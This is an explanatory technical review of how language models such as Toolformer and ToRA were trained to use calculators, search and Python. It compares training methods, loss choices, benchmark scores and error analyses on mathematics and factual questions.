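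The looser rule still raised the total score, and on WebQuestions it produced nearly all of the gain. Under the strict rule, Toolformer searched on only 8.5% of those questions and scored 19.3%, compared with 18.9% with calls turned off. When the call token only had to be among the three most likely next tokens, Toolformer searched on 99.3% and scored 26.3%. Under the strict rule, it thus searched on some of the right questions but missed most of those where a search would have helped.

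The extra calls on T-REx raised accuracy less than the first ones did. If accuracy stayed near 53% on the 40.3% of statements where the model had already called a tool without the ten-token rule, the total of 53.5% under the rule implies that accuracy on the rest rose from 44% to about 54%. That is a gain of 10 points, compared with 32 for the first group. It is a net gain, since some tool replies may have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The team did not count how often this happened.

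### Limits the team reported

Toolformer is limited to one call and cannot chain tools. Unlike WebGPT, it also cannot browse search results or refine a query. If an output is doubtful, Toolformer can ignore it, but it can't reword the search or try a second tool.

Schick and colleagues also found that the exact wording of the input often affected whether the model made a call, which is a further reason to doubt that calls reliably reflect the model's knowledge. The training also ignores how much time or computation a call takes, so even a slow search passes the filter if it improves the prediction enough.

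### Prompted tools against stronger baselines

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* that studies of tool use often choose weak baselines. One common baseline, which the Toolformer paper also used, keeps the tool-use format but switches the tool off. A model without tools may do better if it can also drop the format and reason in its own way.

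The team ran 342 experiments with four models: a later, instruction-following version of GPT-3, Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters), and Flan-PaLM in two sizes (62 billion and 540 billion). They compared five ways of prompting a model to use a calculator or Google Search, on two sets of multi-step factual questions and two sets that need arithmetic. One of the five, called Inline, uses Toolformer's format without its training. Each prompt contained three, five or seven worked examples, which the team wrote themselves because models may have seen the commonly used ones during training.

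The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, averaged over the three prompt lengths.

| Model | Chain of thought, no tools | Inline format, calculator off | Inline format, calculator on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 20.2 | 4.3 | 26.3 |
| Flan-PaLM (62 billion) | 47.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-3 | 58.4 | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion) | 69.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

How much the calculator helped Flan-UL2 depends on the baseline. The calculator multiplied the score by six compared with the same format with the calculator off. But chain of thought did nearly as well without any tool, and with five or seven examples it matched the calculator. For the two largest models, the calculator lowered the score.

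A method without tools scored highest in nine of the 15 combinations of model and question set with full results. The clearest gain from tools was on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions, where search raised GPT-3's score by about five points over the best baseline. Tools did not help more on questions with rare names or large numbers, where they would be expected to help most. They also made prompts five to ten times longer and answers two to five times longer.

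Jacovi and colleagues then examined 50 wrong answers from models with tools. In the calculator tasks, about 80% of the errors came from a wrong call and 20% from wrong reasoning after a correct call. In the search tasks, about 60% came from a wrong call, 30% from wrong reasoning and 10% from a bad search result.

These experiments involved no fine-tuning, so they do not show that Toolformer's training failed, but their criticism of baselines does apply to Toolformer. Its competitors had no worked examples, which may partly explain its large advantage on arithmetic. Jacovi (2024) concluded in a plain-language summary of the work, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, that training models to use tools looked more promising than prompting them.

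### Toolformer's training on newer models

Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), including one of Toolformer's creators, ran a more direct test in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*. They applied Toolformer's method to Meta's Llama 2 and compared the result with the same model given eight worked examples and no tools.

The version with 7 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-J, scored almost the same with Toolformer's method as with worked examples: 17.6% against 16.4% on GSM8K, 48.6% against 47.9% on ASDiv, and 37.1% against 38.4% on SVAMP. For the chat version with 70 billion parameters, Toolformer's method raised scores by about three points on ASDiv and SVAMP but lowered them by nearly four on GSM8K. On Natural Questions, it raised the large model's score by three points and slightly lowered the small chat model's. With worked examples and no calculator, a newer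 model of GPT-J's size solved more of ASDiv than the original Toolformer did with a calculator, even under stricter scoring.

Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues point out that in multi-step problems one tool call often uses the output of the previous one, and that Toolformer's training contains no such sequences. Web pages may also contain too little mathematical reasoning. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of their Toolformer further, on solved problems from GSM8K and ASDiv. It reached 36.0% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% for the same base model fine-tuned on such solutions without tools.

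Their own method, Chain-of-Abstraction, has the model write the whole solution with placeholders such as y1 for unknown results, which an equation solver then fills in. It reached 38.3%. Human reviewers checked 200 of its answers and found no arithmetic errors, but 60.4% contained reasoning errors. For mathematics, the model also completes its reasoning before any result comes back, so it cannot adjust that reasoning if a result looks wrong.

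### Self-training that called too often

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, tested whether a newer model could learn to use tools from its own attempts. They gave the 8-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Llama 3 descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator. They then had it answer about 17,500 training questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. Unlike Toolformer's filter, this method needs an answer key, and it keeps a tool call even if the model would have been right without it.

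The team fine-tuned one version of the model only on correct attempts that included a tool call, and another on all correct attempts. They tested both versions on GSM8K and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, which was not used in training. The table gives results on the validation questions.

| Llama 3 (8 billion) | GSM8K: calls per 100 questions | GSM8K: % correct | PopQA: calls per 100 questions | PopQA: % correct |
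|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0 | 66.9 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Tools described in the prompt | 7.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| Fine-tuned on attempts with calls | 75.2 | 48.6 | 84.8 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all correct attempts | 5.1 | 64.6 | 34.7 | 35.7 |

Training only on attempts that included tool calls made the model call tools ten times as often on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by almost 16 points. The model trained on all correct attempts rarely called tools on grade-school problems, most of which it could solve without them, and called them much more often on obscure subjects. On the separate test questions, this model scored 3.7 points higher than the model without tools on PopQA and 1.4 points higher on TriviaQA, but 1.9 points lower on GSM8K and 0.5 points lower on Natural Questions.

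Luo and colleagues used a stronger starting model than GPT-J and a different filter, so their scores do not show what Toolformer would have gained. Their results do follow the same pattern as Toolformer's on T-REx under the strict rule, where calls helped most on statements the model could not complete alone. Toolformer, too, trained only on pages with surviving calls, although most of the text on those pages is an example of writing without a call.

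The same pattern appears in a larger comparison, *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight systems with and without tools. Search raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by an average of 25.9 points, while scores on GSM8K and MATH fell slightly on average. Qwen3, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 5.8% to 45.0% on SimpleQA but dropped from 96.8% to 88.0% on MATH. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which answered far more SimpleQA questions correctly without tools than Qwen3 did, fell from 46.2% to 40.4% when it had them.

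Two of Luo and colleagues' examples show how a tool call can spoil an answer that the model gets right without one. In one problem, Peter's locker measures 5 cubic inches and is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. Without tools, Llama 3 correctly answered 40 cubic inches for Timothy's locker. With the calculator, it correctly wrote in its explanation that it should multiply 5 by 4, but it sent the call 1/4 * 5. The calculator returned 1.25, which the model took as the size of Zack's locker, and it answered 2.5. That would make Zack's locker smaller than Peter's, which contradicts the question.

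The other question asked in which US state Nicole Kidman was born. Without tools, the model correctly answered Hawaii. When it searched for her name, the engine returned a page about *Rabbit Hole*, a film she starred in. The model identified that the page did not contain her birthplace, but it gave no answer instead of answering Hawaii.

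## How ToRA was trained

ToRA, short for Tool-integrated Reasoning Agent, learned from complete solutions to mathematics problems, in which written reasoning, Python programs and the programs' outputs alternate. These solutions could show one tool call building on another, which Toolformer's training pages never did. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write about 16,000 of these solutions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, to imitate them, and then used the fine-tuned models to produce more. They selected solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. Solutions in which a model rightly rejects a tool output could pass this test, but the procedure probably produced few of them.

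### The loop of reasoning, program and output

ToRA's algorithm builds a trajectory, the full record of one solution, as follows:

1. The trajectory starts empty.
2. The model reads the question and the trajectory so far, and writes a piece of reasoning.
3. If the reasoning contains a final answer, which the model marks by putting it in a box, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a Python program and then a marker that opens an output block. At the marker, the software halts generation and runs the program.
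5. The software adds the program's output, or its error message, to the trajectory and returns to step 2.
6. After the third program, the procedure stops even if there is no answer.

A finished trajectory has the form r₁a₁o₁ r₂a₂o₂ … rₙ, where r is reasoning, a is a program and o is the program's output. The last r contains the answer, whereas PAL takes the first output as the answer.

As printed, the algorithm ends with the third output, so the model can respond to the first two outputs but not to the third. In one of the paper's failure cases, for example, the task was to add up all whole numbers from 0 to 8 at which a given curve lies above the line y = x. The correct answer is 26, but three programs in a row failed with an error, and the software recorded the last error message as ToRA's answer.

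The trained models rarely came near this limit. They averaged 1.02 programs per problem, so in most cases they wrote one program, read one output and answered.

### An output that did not fit the question

GPT-4's prompt contained instructions and worked examples. The first example asks for the point (0, −3√3, 3) in spherical coordinates, which are the distance ρ from the origin, the angle θ around the vertical axis and the angle φ down from that axis. The question requires θ to be at least 0 and less than 2π. The solution has four steps:

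- The reasoning gives the formulas ρ = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = arctan(y/x) and φ = arccos(z/ρ).
- A program applies them to the point, and Python returns (6, −π/2, π/3).
- The reasoning notes that −π/2 is outside the required range and adds 2π.
- The final answer is (6, 3π/2, π/3).

Python's output of −π/2 is geometrically correct, because it is the same direction as 3π/2, but it breaks a condition in the question that the program did not account for. A program-only method would have submitted −π/2 and been marked wrong. In the written reasoning, the model catches the mismatch by comparing the output with the question, but it does not check the computation itself.

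The paper gives three more worked examples, on binary arithmetic, a projection matrix and an inequality. In each, the reasoning after the output only restates that output in the required notation. None of the four examples includes a crash or a wrong output.

### GPT-4's solutions

The questions came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which have about 7,500 questions each, all with known answers. The team added the worked examples because GPT-4's output format was somewhat chaotic without them. They also instructed GPT-4 to keep fractions, square roots and π exact, which avoids the kind of rounding error that Toolformer's calculator introduces.

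GPT-4 first attempted each question once, with greedy decoding. It solved 94.4% of the GSM8K questions and 64.3% of the MATH questions. For each question GPT-4 got wrong, the team sampled ten more attempts with some randomness and kept up to four correct ones. This raised the share of questions with a correct solution to 98.2% for GSM8K and 83.1% for MATH.

The team removed every trajectory with a wrong answer. They also removed every trajectory in which a program had failed to run, even if GPT-4 had then repaired it and answered correctly. They said they did this to keep the model from learning incorrect intermediate steps. This left 15,538 trajectories, 7,657 for GSM8K and 7,881 for MATH.

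Hard questions are underrepresented in the training corpus. MATH grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, and the corpus has a valid solution for 97.7% of level 1 problems but only 68.0% of level 5 problems. The problems that programs most often get wrong therefore probably supplied the fewest examples.

### Hints that made GPT-4 ignore its tools

Gou and colleagues first showed GPT-4 the human-written solutions that come with the MATH problems as hints. GPT-4 tended to copy the hints and ignore the tool outputs, especially when the two disagreed. The team judged the resulting trajectories to be poor, so it dropped the hints and settled on repeated attempts instead.

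The paper does not report how often this happened, or whether the hint or the output was right. The human solutions are mostly correct, so when the hint and the output disagreed, GPT-4's program was usually wrong. GPT-4 would then often have reached the correct answer by ignoring the output, and a filter that checks only the final answer would have kept the trajectory. The resulting training examples would show outputs being rejected without a stated reason, because they would not include the hint.

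Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, ran into a similar problem with Mistral's open model Mixtral. When they showed it the human solutions, it solved many more training problems, but many of its programs just printed the answer it had been shown. The output of such a program matches that answer even if the reasoning is wrong, so a match doesn't show that the reasoning is right. The team tried to filter these solutions out, but the copying took too many forms.

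To fix this, they replaced each calculated number in the human solution with a letter, so 7 + 2 = 9 became 7 + 2 = M. The model could still follow the plan but had to calculate the numbers itself. The share of MATH training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 80.1% without hints to 85.9% with these altered solutions as hints.

### Which parts of a solution the loss covers

Gou and colleagues call the first round of fine-tuning imitation learning, because the model learns to write what GPT-4 wrote. For a question q, the loss on one trajectory is

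loss = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢaᵢ | q, r₁a₁o₁ … rᵢ₋₁aᵢ₋₁oᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the rounds, and the last round has reasoning but no program. The tool outputs appear only to the right of the bar, as text that the model reads before it continues. In the spherical-coordinates example, the loss would cover the formulas, the program and the sentence that adds 2π, but not the output (6, −π/2, π/3). (The paper prints the sum as starting with the second round, which would leave out the first program. This is probably a slip, because a model trained that way would get no practice in starting a solution.)

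Toolformer's training loss, unlike ToRA's, covered the inserted tool outputs, so it rewarded GPT-J for predicting the 0.29 that follows 400 / 1400. That skill has no direct use, because the software always supplies the output.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this choice in *MathCoder*, the month after ToRA appeared. They fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama on solutions that, like ToRA's, combine reasoning, code and outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

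| Outputs counted in the training loss | Source of outputs during the test | GSM8K | MATH | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The model's own prediction | 54.1 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Yes | Python | 79.9 | 45.9 | 69.1 |
| No | Python | 81.7 | 45.2 | 70.2 |

Leaving the outputs out of the loss raised the average by only 1.1 points and slightly lowered the score on MATH. Toshniwal and colleagues kept them in. Training on outputs could still help a model detect wrong ones, since it might learn roughly what a program should return. But in the first row, the model that predicted its own outputs solved only half as many problems, which suggests that such expectations would be unreliable. The experiment measured only accuracy, with or without a working interpreter, so it does not show how either kind of model responds to a wrong output.

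### Output space shaping

GPT-4's corpus contains just one solution for most questions, although there are usually many ways to solve a problem. Gou and colleagues worried that a model trained on it would be too rigid and would still misuse its tools, so they added a second stage, which they call output space shaping.

The ToRA team first fine-tuned the CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on GPT-4's corpus, then sampled 64 trajectories for each training question. They kept those with a correct answer and no tool errors, and had 233,000 after removing duplicates.

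They also used the failed attempts. They had observed that most wrong trajectories go wrong partway through, so the earlier lines are often still correct. They cut each wrong trajectory off after different lines and had a teacher model complete it, running programs as usual. The teacher was the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama they had trained on the corpus GPT-4 generated. This produced 69,000 corrected trajectories.

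Take the shop that sold 299 lamps at $89 each and gave refunds for nine of them. Suppose a model's wrong solution has these four lines:

1. The shop sold 299 lamps at $89 each.
2. A program multiplies 299 by 89.
3. Python returns 26,611.
4. The shop took in $26,611.

If the software cuts the solution after line 1, the teacher can mention the refunds and have Python multiply 290 by 89, so the corrected trajectory contains no mistake. If the software cuts it after line 3, the teacher has to continue from a correct product that doesn't answer the question. To reach $25,810, it must go back to the question, notice the refunds and subtract 9 × 89 = 801. Only the later cut gives an example of a model that doesn't accept a tool's output as the final answer.

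The team randomly selected up to four trajectories per question from the combined pool of 302,000 sampled and corrected trajectories and added them to GPT-4's corpus. The final training set had 69,000 trajectories, which is coincidentally also the number of corrected trajectories. About 53,000 of the training trajectories came from the pool, and the paper does not report how many of those were corrected ones. The team trained all the final ToRA models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on this set.

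### What the selection rules teach about doubt

The paper does not discuss when a model should doubt a tool output, so what follows is an inference from the procedure. The table applies the rules for the GPT-4-generated corpus to five kinds of trajectory.

| What happens in the trajectory | Final answer | In GPT-4's corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right and the model uses it | Right | Yes |
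| The output is wrong and the model accepts it | Wrong | No |
| The output is wrong and the model corrects it | Right | Yes |
| The output is right and the model replaces it with its own wrong result | Wrong | No |
| The program crashes and the model repairs it | Right | No |

Selecting solutions by their final answer is better suited than Toolformer's filter to teaching a model to doubt silent tool errors. Checking against the answer key removes most examples in which the model wrongly trusts or wrongly doubts a tool's output, and it allows examples in which the model catches a wrong output. It cannot exclude solutions that reach the right answer by luck, such as when two mistakes cancel out. Toshniwal and colleagues, who also selected by final answer, described correct answers with flawed reasoning as rare in their data, but this was an impression, not a count.

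However, the rule can only keep what GPT-4 produced. GPT-4 solved most of the questions at the first attempt, and the worked examples it imitated each show a single program whose output is correct. The program's output is therefore probably correct in most of the corpus, and a model can imitate all of those solutions by restating whatever Python returns.

Outside researchers could not easily check how many exceptions there are. The team released the models, the training scripts and some example data in Microsoft's *ToRA* code repository (2023), but stated there that the corpus was still under internal review. Toshniwal and colleagues listed the corpus as unreleased in early 2024.

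*MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance, noting that the solutions in ToRA's data and similar sets are mostly code with little written analysis. The paper argued that this leads models to overlook common sense. In its example, a GSM-Hard question with an absurdly large number leads to a negative number of cups. ToRA dropped the minus sign in its closing sentence and did not mention the problem, while the paper's own model, trained on solutions with more written analysis, wrote that the number made no sense. This is a single example chosen by the makers of a competing model.

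The filter removed every solution containing a crashed program from GPT-4's corpus. Later data suggest that such a filter can discard many correct solutions. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to use Python by reinforcement learning and examined 960 of its attempts at problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition. Of the 345 correct attempts, 39.4% contained at least one program that failed to run, and ToRA's filter would have removed those attempts.

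Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages help because they force the model to reconsider, whereas when code runs, the model tends to accept the output without further checks. Their figures support this only in part. In about 5% of the correct attempts, the model followed a failed program with one that ran. In another 34.5%, even the last program failed. Crashes were also more common in the wrong attempts, 64.0% of which included one. The other 36.0% contained only code that ran.

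Output space shaping may have returned some examples of recovery to the training data. If the software cut a failed solution after a crash or a misleading output, and the teacher still reached the right answer, the corrected trajectory shows a recovery. But the paper does not report how many such cases there were, and it calls the corrected trajectories valid, a word it otherwise uses only for solutions without tool errors. If the team applied the same definition here, the corrected trajectories contain no crashes either, and they can teach recovery only from misleading outputs.

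The trained models did try to recover from errors. In one of the paper's success cases, the question asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. ToRA's first program returned a formula containing an unknown, a. ToRA wrote that the solution was incorrect, factored 133 into 7 × 19 and 1 × 133, and found the right answer, 13² + 6² = 205. It is unclear whether it learned to do this from corrected trajectories or could already do it before fine-tuning. This error was also easier to catch than a plausible but wrong number would have been, because the answer could not contain an unknown.

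Corrected trajectories may also teach the model to make mistakes, not just fix them. The paper mentions no change to the loss for these trajectories, so the loss presumably covers the failed model's lines as well as the teacher's, including the mistake if the failed output was cut after it.

Some later methods avoid this. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains models that work by typing commands into a computer, also has a teacher continue a student's failed attempts, but it computes the loss only on the teacher's text. The student's errors remain in the context for the model to respond to. The method yielded about 10,000 examples of recovering from errors.

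*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when training data contain no errors. After fine-tuning, a customer-support model repeated the same tool call after an empty result in about 5 to 7% of cases, even when an automatic guard returned a message that the call had already been made. The remedy was to add repeated calls to the training examples, followed by the guard's message and a sensible response. As in *ReTerm*, the loss excluded the inserted mistakes.

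Other teams have explicitly trained models to recover from failed tool calls. For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers inserted seven kinds of tool failure into existing trajectories, cut each trajectory off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, which gave more than 50,000 examples. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that smaller models often respond to a failed call by repeating invalid ones. Its reinforcement learning method has the model practise recovering from its own failed calls, which raised the recovery rate of an 8-billion-parameter model by 5.7 percentage points. Both methods deal mainly with failures that software can detect, such as timeouts and error messages, so models get less practice with wrong numbers that look normal.

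## What ToRA gained on mathematics problems

ToRA gained most on competition mathematics. Its smallest version solved about twice as many MATH problems as the best earlier open model, which had ten times as many parameters, and a mid-sized version came within one percentage point of GPT-4 with PAL. On grade-school problems, its lead over other open models was much smaller. In a separate comparison, models that wrote reasoning around their code scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on MATH than models that submitted a program's output as the answer. Repeated checking can explain little of that gain, because ToRA seldom ran a second program.

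### The scores

Gou and colleagues built ToRA models on Llama 2 and ToRA-Code models on CodeLlama. They tested both on GSM8K and MATH, whose training questions were used to train the models, and on eight datasets not used in training: GSM-Hard, SVAMP, ASDiv, the four parts of MAWPS, and TabMWP, whose questions require reading a table. One TabMWP question gives a chart of the weights students lifted and asks how many lifted at least 28 pounds.

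The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The average counts MAWPS as one set, so it is the mean of seven scores. WizardMath is a version of Llama 2 trained to solve problems by reasoning in words, without tools.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-70B | 81.6 | 22.7 | 63.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B with PAL | 53.3 | 23.9 | 60.7 |
| ToRA-7B | 68.8 | 40.1 | 62.4 |
| ToRA-Code-7B | 72.6 | 44.6 | 66.5 |
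| ToRA-Code-34B | 80.7 | 50.8 | 74.8 |
| ToRA-70B | 84.3 | 49.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 92.0 | 42.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 with PAL | 94.2 | 51.8 | 86.4 |

In the abstract, Gou and colleagues attribute the 44.6% on MATH to ToRA-7B, but their results table lists it under ToRA-Code-7B. ToRA-7B, which was built on plain Llama 2, scored 40.1%. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two sizes where the team tried both base models, starting from the one with extra training on code raised accuracy by about five points.

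At 70 billion parameters, ToRA led WizardMath by 27 points on MATH but by less than three on GSM8K. GSM8K's grade-school problems need only a few simple calculations, which a large model mostly gets right without Python. MATH problems often involve solving equations or searching through many cases, and a program can do both.

ToRA-Code-34B beat GPT-4 with chain of thought on MATH and nearly matched GPT-4 with PAL. It did better than GPT-4 with PAL on difficulty levels 1 to 4, but on level 5, the hardest, it solved 27.3% of the problems while GPT-4 with PAL solved 30.0%. Across all the test sets, GPT-4 with PAL was well ahead.

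### Words, programs, or both

The models also differ in their training data, so these scores do not show how much ToRA's format helped. To isolate its effect, Gou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the MATH test in three ways, each with worked examples. GPT-4 solved 42.5% of the problems when it reasoned only in words, 51.8% when it wrote only a program, and 61.6% when it alternated between reasoning and code as ToRA does. The last score is almost 11 points higher than that of ToRA-Code-34B, which was trained on GPT-4's solutions.

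They then trained Llama 2 on equal amounts of MATH data to answer in words, in programs, or by alternating between the two. They left out output space shaping, the second training stage, which added the models' own solutions. Alternating scored 29.0 points higher than words alone and 6.7 points higher than programs alone. Llama 2 thus gained 22.3 points by writing programs instead of words, whereas GPT-4 gained 9.3. The difference would make sense if the weaker model made more mistakes in calculation and algebra.

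The value of the written reasoning varied by subject. The table compares ToRA-Code-34B with a version trained to write programs without reasoning. It also compares GPT-4 using PAL with GPT-4 using the alternating format.

| Subject | ToRA-Code-34B, program only | ToRA-Code-34B | GPT-4 with PAL | GPT-4, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus | 15.8 | 34.6 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| Intermediate algebra | 28.3 | 38.9 | 32.8 | 40.0 |
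| Algebra | 57.5 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| Geometry | 18.0 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Number theory | 52.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Prealgebra | 58.6 | 63.7 | 73.9 | 82.2 |
| Counting and probability | 40.7 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| All | 41.9 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 61.6 |

Without written reasoning, ToRA-Code-34B solved fewer than half as many precalculus problems, and the other sizes dropped by about as much. In counting and probability, the reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-4, by contrast, gained most in algebra and less than average in precalculus, so the subjects that benefit most depend on the model. The paper does not make clear whether the program-only models also went through output space shaping. If they did not, that stage accounts for up to 3.4 points of the 8.9-point gap between the two versions of ToRA-Code-34B.

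Gou and colleagues describe three uses for the written parts: planning the program, correcting errors, and turning the output into a final answer. In their planning example, the task is to find the real number that is not in the domain of 1 / (|x² − 6x + 8| + |x² + x − 6|). Before writing any code, ToRA reasoned that the function is undefined where the denominator is zero, which happens only if both quadratics are zero. The program then found their only shared root, x = 2.

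The example of a final answer is less convincing, although the ToRA paper lists it as a success. The problem asks for the sum of (k + 2) / (k! + (k + 1)! + (k + 2)!) from k = 1 to infinity. Python returned the sum unevaluated. ToRA then wrongly wrote that it "does not converge to a simple expression" and gave the sum itself as the answer. Each term equals 1/(k + 1)! − 1/(k + 2)!, so neighbouring terms cancel and the total is 1/2. The scoring program may have accepted the answer because the unevaluated sum does equal 1/2.

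### One program per problem

Gou and colleagues cite ToRA's average of 1.02 programs per problem as evidence of its speed. If every solution contained at least one program, at most 2% contained a second. The real share may be slightly higher, since a few solutions had no program. Harder problems probably needed more attempts, but not many more. If the average covers all ten test sets, MATH makes up 36% of the questions, so even if all the extra programs were for MATH problems, the average there would be only about 1.06.

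ToRA therefore seldom tested an output by running more code. It could still check an output in words, which the program count does not capture. The worked example in GPT-4's prompt does this when it changes −π/2 to 3π/2. But most of the gain from ToRA's format over a program alone must have come from the reasoning before the single program and the sentences after it. This is less certain for GPT-4, because the paper does not report how many programs it used, and some of its 9.8-point gain may have come from repairing programs that crashed.

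### The gain from output space shaping

Output space shaping raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. The gain on MATH was smaller for larger models, falling from 4.4 points for ToRA-Code-7B to 2.4 for ToRA-70B. For ToRA-Code-13B, shaping made little difference on the two easiest levels of MATH but added 5.4 to 5.7 points on levels 3 to 5.

The team also tried adding only the models' own correct solutions, without the failed attempts that a teacher model had corrected. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, while adding both raised it by up to 4.5 points with the same amount of training data. The corrected attempts seem to have helped, but one figure is an average and the other a maximum, so they don't show by how much. The experiment measured only accuracy, and the models may have learned better methods from these examples without becoming more willing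 to doubt an output.

### Where programs and tools did not help

In Gou and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT scored lower with PAL than with chain of thought on all the easier sets of word problems, as the table shows.

| Test | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| SVAMP | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| ASDiv | 87.3 | 81.0 |
| MAWPS | 94.6 | 89.4 |
| MATH | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| TabMWP | 69.1 | 79.9 |
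| GSM-Hard | 55.9 | 67.6 |

PAL raised scores on problems with large numbers, harder mathematics or data in a table. It lowered the other scores by two to six points, and raised the average of all seven by only one point.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, also found that ChatGPT scored lower with PAL than with chain of thought on GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv. They examined 100 GSM8K questions that ChatGPT had solved with only one of the two methods, 50 for each. Chain of thought's failures were more often due to miscalculation or poor handling of a problem's parts. PAL's were more often due to the program leaving out a crucial detail, or to the problem requiring working backwards from a result.

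ChatGPT then chose between the chain-of-thought and PAL solutions whenever their answers differed. It saw the PAL program but not its output, so it had to judge the method instead of the result. This raised its GSM8K score to 82.6%, compared with 80.8% for chain of thought and 79.2% for PAL in the same tests.

On TabMWP, ToRA-7B scored 42.4%, below the 47.3% of CodeLlama-7B with PAL, and the gap grew to 12 points at 13 billion parameters. CodeLlama had the advantage of extra training on code and worked examples in its prompt, whereas the ToRA models answered without examples. ToRA-Code-7B, which also had the extra training on code, scored 51.6%, and ToRA-70B scored 74.0% against 59.5% for Llama 2 with PAL.

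ToRA also showed a broader weakness on altered questions. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested models on eight variations of every GSM8K test question, made for example by changing the numbers, adding a step or inserting an irrelevant fact. ToRA-7B's accuracy fell from 67.5% on the original questions to 43.6% on the variations, and ToRA-13B's fell from 71.8% to 47.9%. MetaMath, another fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, reasons only in words, and its accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 66.7% to 44.4%. Python prevents arithmetic slips, but most of these variations change what needs to be calculated.

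One kind of variation removes a fact that the solution needs, and the correct response is to point out that it is missing. The accuracy of the open models dropped by nearly 100% on these questions. Running code does not prevent this failure, because a program that fills the gap with an invented number can run without an error.

### The comparison with Toolformer

Gou and colleagues' results table also includes the scores Schick and colleagues had published for Toolformer. ToRA-7B scored 68.2% on SVAMP against Toolformer's 29.4%, 73.9% on ASDiv against 40.4%, and 88.8% on MAWPS against 44.0%. The models are about the same size, but this is not a like-for-like comparison of two ways to teach tool use.

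Toolformer started from GPT-J, an older and weaker model than Llama 2. Fewer than 4,000 of the web pages it learned from contained calculator calls, while ToRA learned from 69,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Toolformer could make one call to a calculator with four operations, whereas ToRA could run three Python programs with libraries for algebra. The scoring also differed, since Toolformer's scoring usually took the first number it wrote as its answer.

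Much of the gap comes from the starting model. With worked examples and no tools, plain Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 38.0%, 50.7% and 60.9% on the same three sets, higher than Toolformer on each. A later experiment allows a fairer comparison because it applied Toolformer's training to this same Llama 2 model. ToRA-7B still scored 31 points higher on SVAMP and 25 points higher on ASDiv. Both the format and the training data contribute to that remaining gap, and no experiment here separates their effects.

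MATH no longer distinguishes the best models, and Vals AI no longer runs *MATH 500*, its test on 500 MATH problems, on new releases. As of January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on that test, 96.4%.

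## Wrong answers ToRA accepted from code that ran

ToRA usually ran a single program per problem, so its accuracy depended on how well it read that program's output. Gou and colleagues classified 100 of its failures on MATH by cause. In 18 of them, the program kept crashing. In most of the others, the code probably ran normally but ToRA still gave a wrong answer, and sometimes a single division would have revealed the error. Checking outputs does not always raise a model's score, however. GSM-Hard's questions contain unrealistic numbers, so a model can lose credit for objecting to an impossible result that the benchmark counts as correct.

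### What went wrong in 100 solutions

The team picked the solutions at random and assigned each one a single cause. The paper prints one example of each cause, and the last column describes it.

| Cause | Share | What happened in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error (wrong steps or a missed condition) | 38% | Code ran and returned a wrong number |
| Misread diagram | 21% | Code ran and returned a wrong number |
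| Inappropriate tool use | 10% | Code ran and returned a formula |
| Syntax error | 9% | Three programs failed in a row |
| Runtime error | 9% | One program failed, and ToRA went on in words |
| Hallucination (invented numbers or answers) | 5% | Code ran and returned a wrong number |
| Grading error | 5% | Code ran, and ToRA's answer was right |
| Not expressible as code | 3% | ToRA wrote no code |

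Syntax and runtime errors, which produce an error message, make up 18% of the sample. The grading errors are not ToRA's mistakes. In the paper's example, ToRA gave the roots of an equation as −1/12 and 1/2, and the scoring program rejected them because the answer key lists 1/2 first. In the example without code, ToRA had to choose the graph of −f(x) from five pictures and flipped the original graph left to right instead of upside down.

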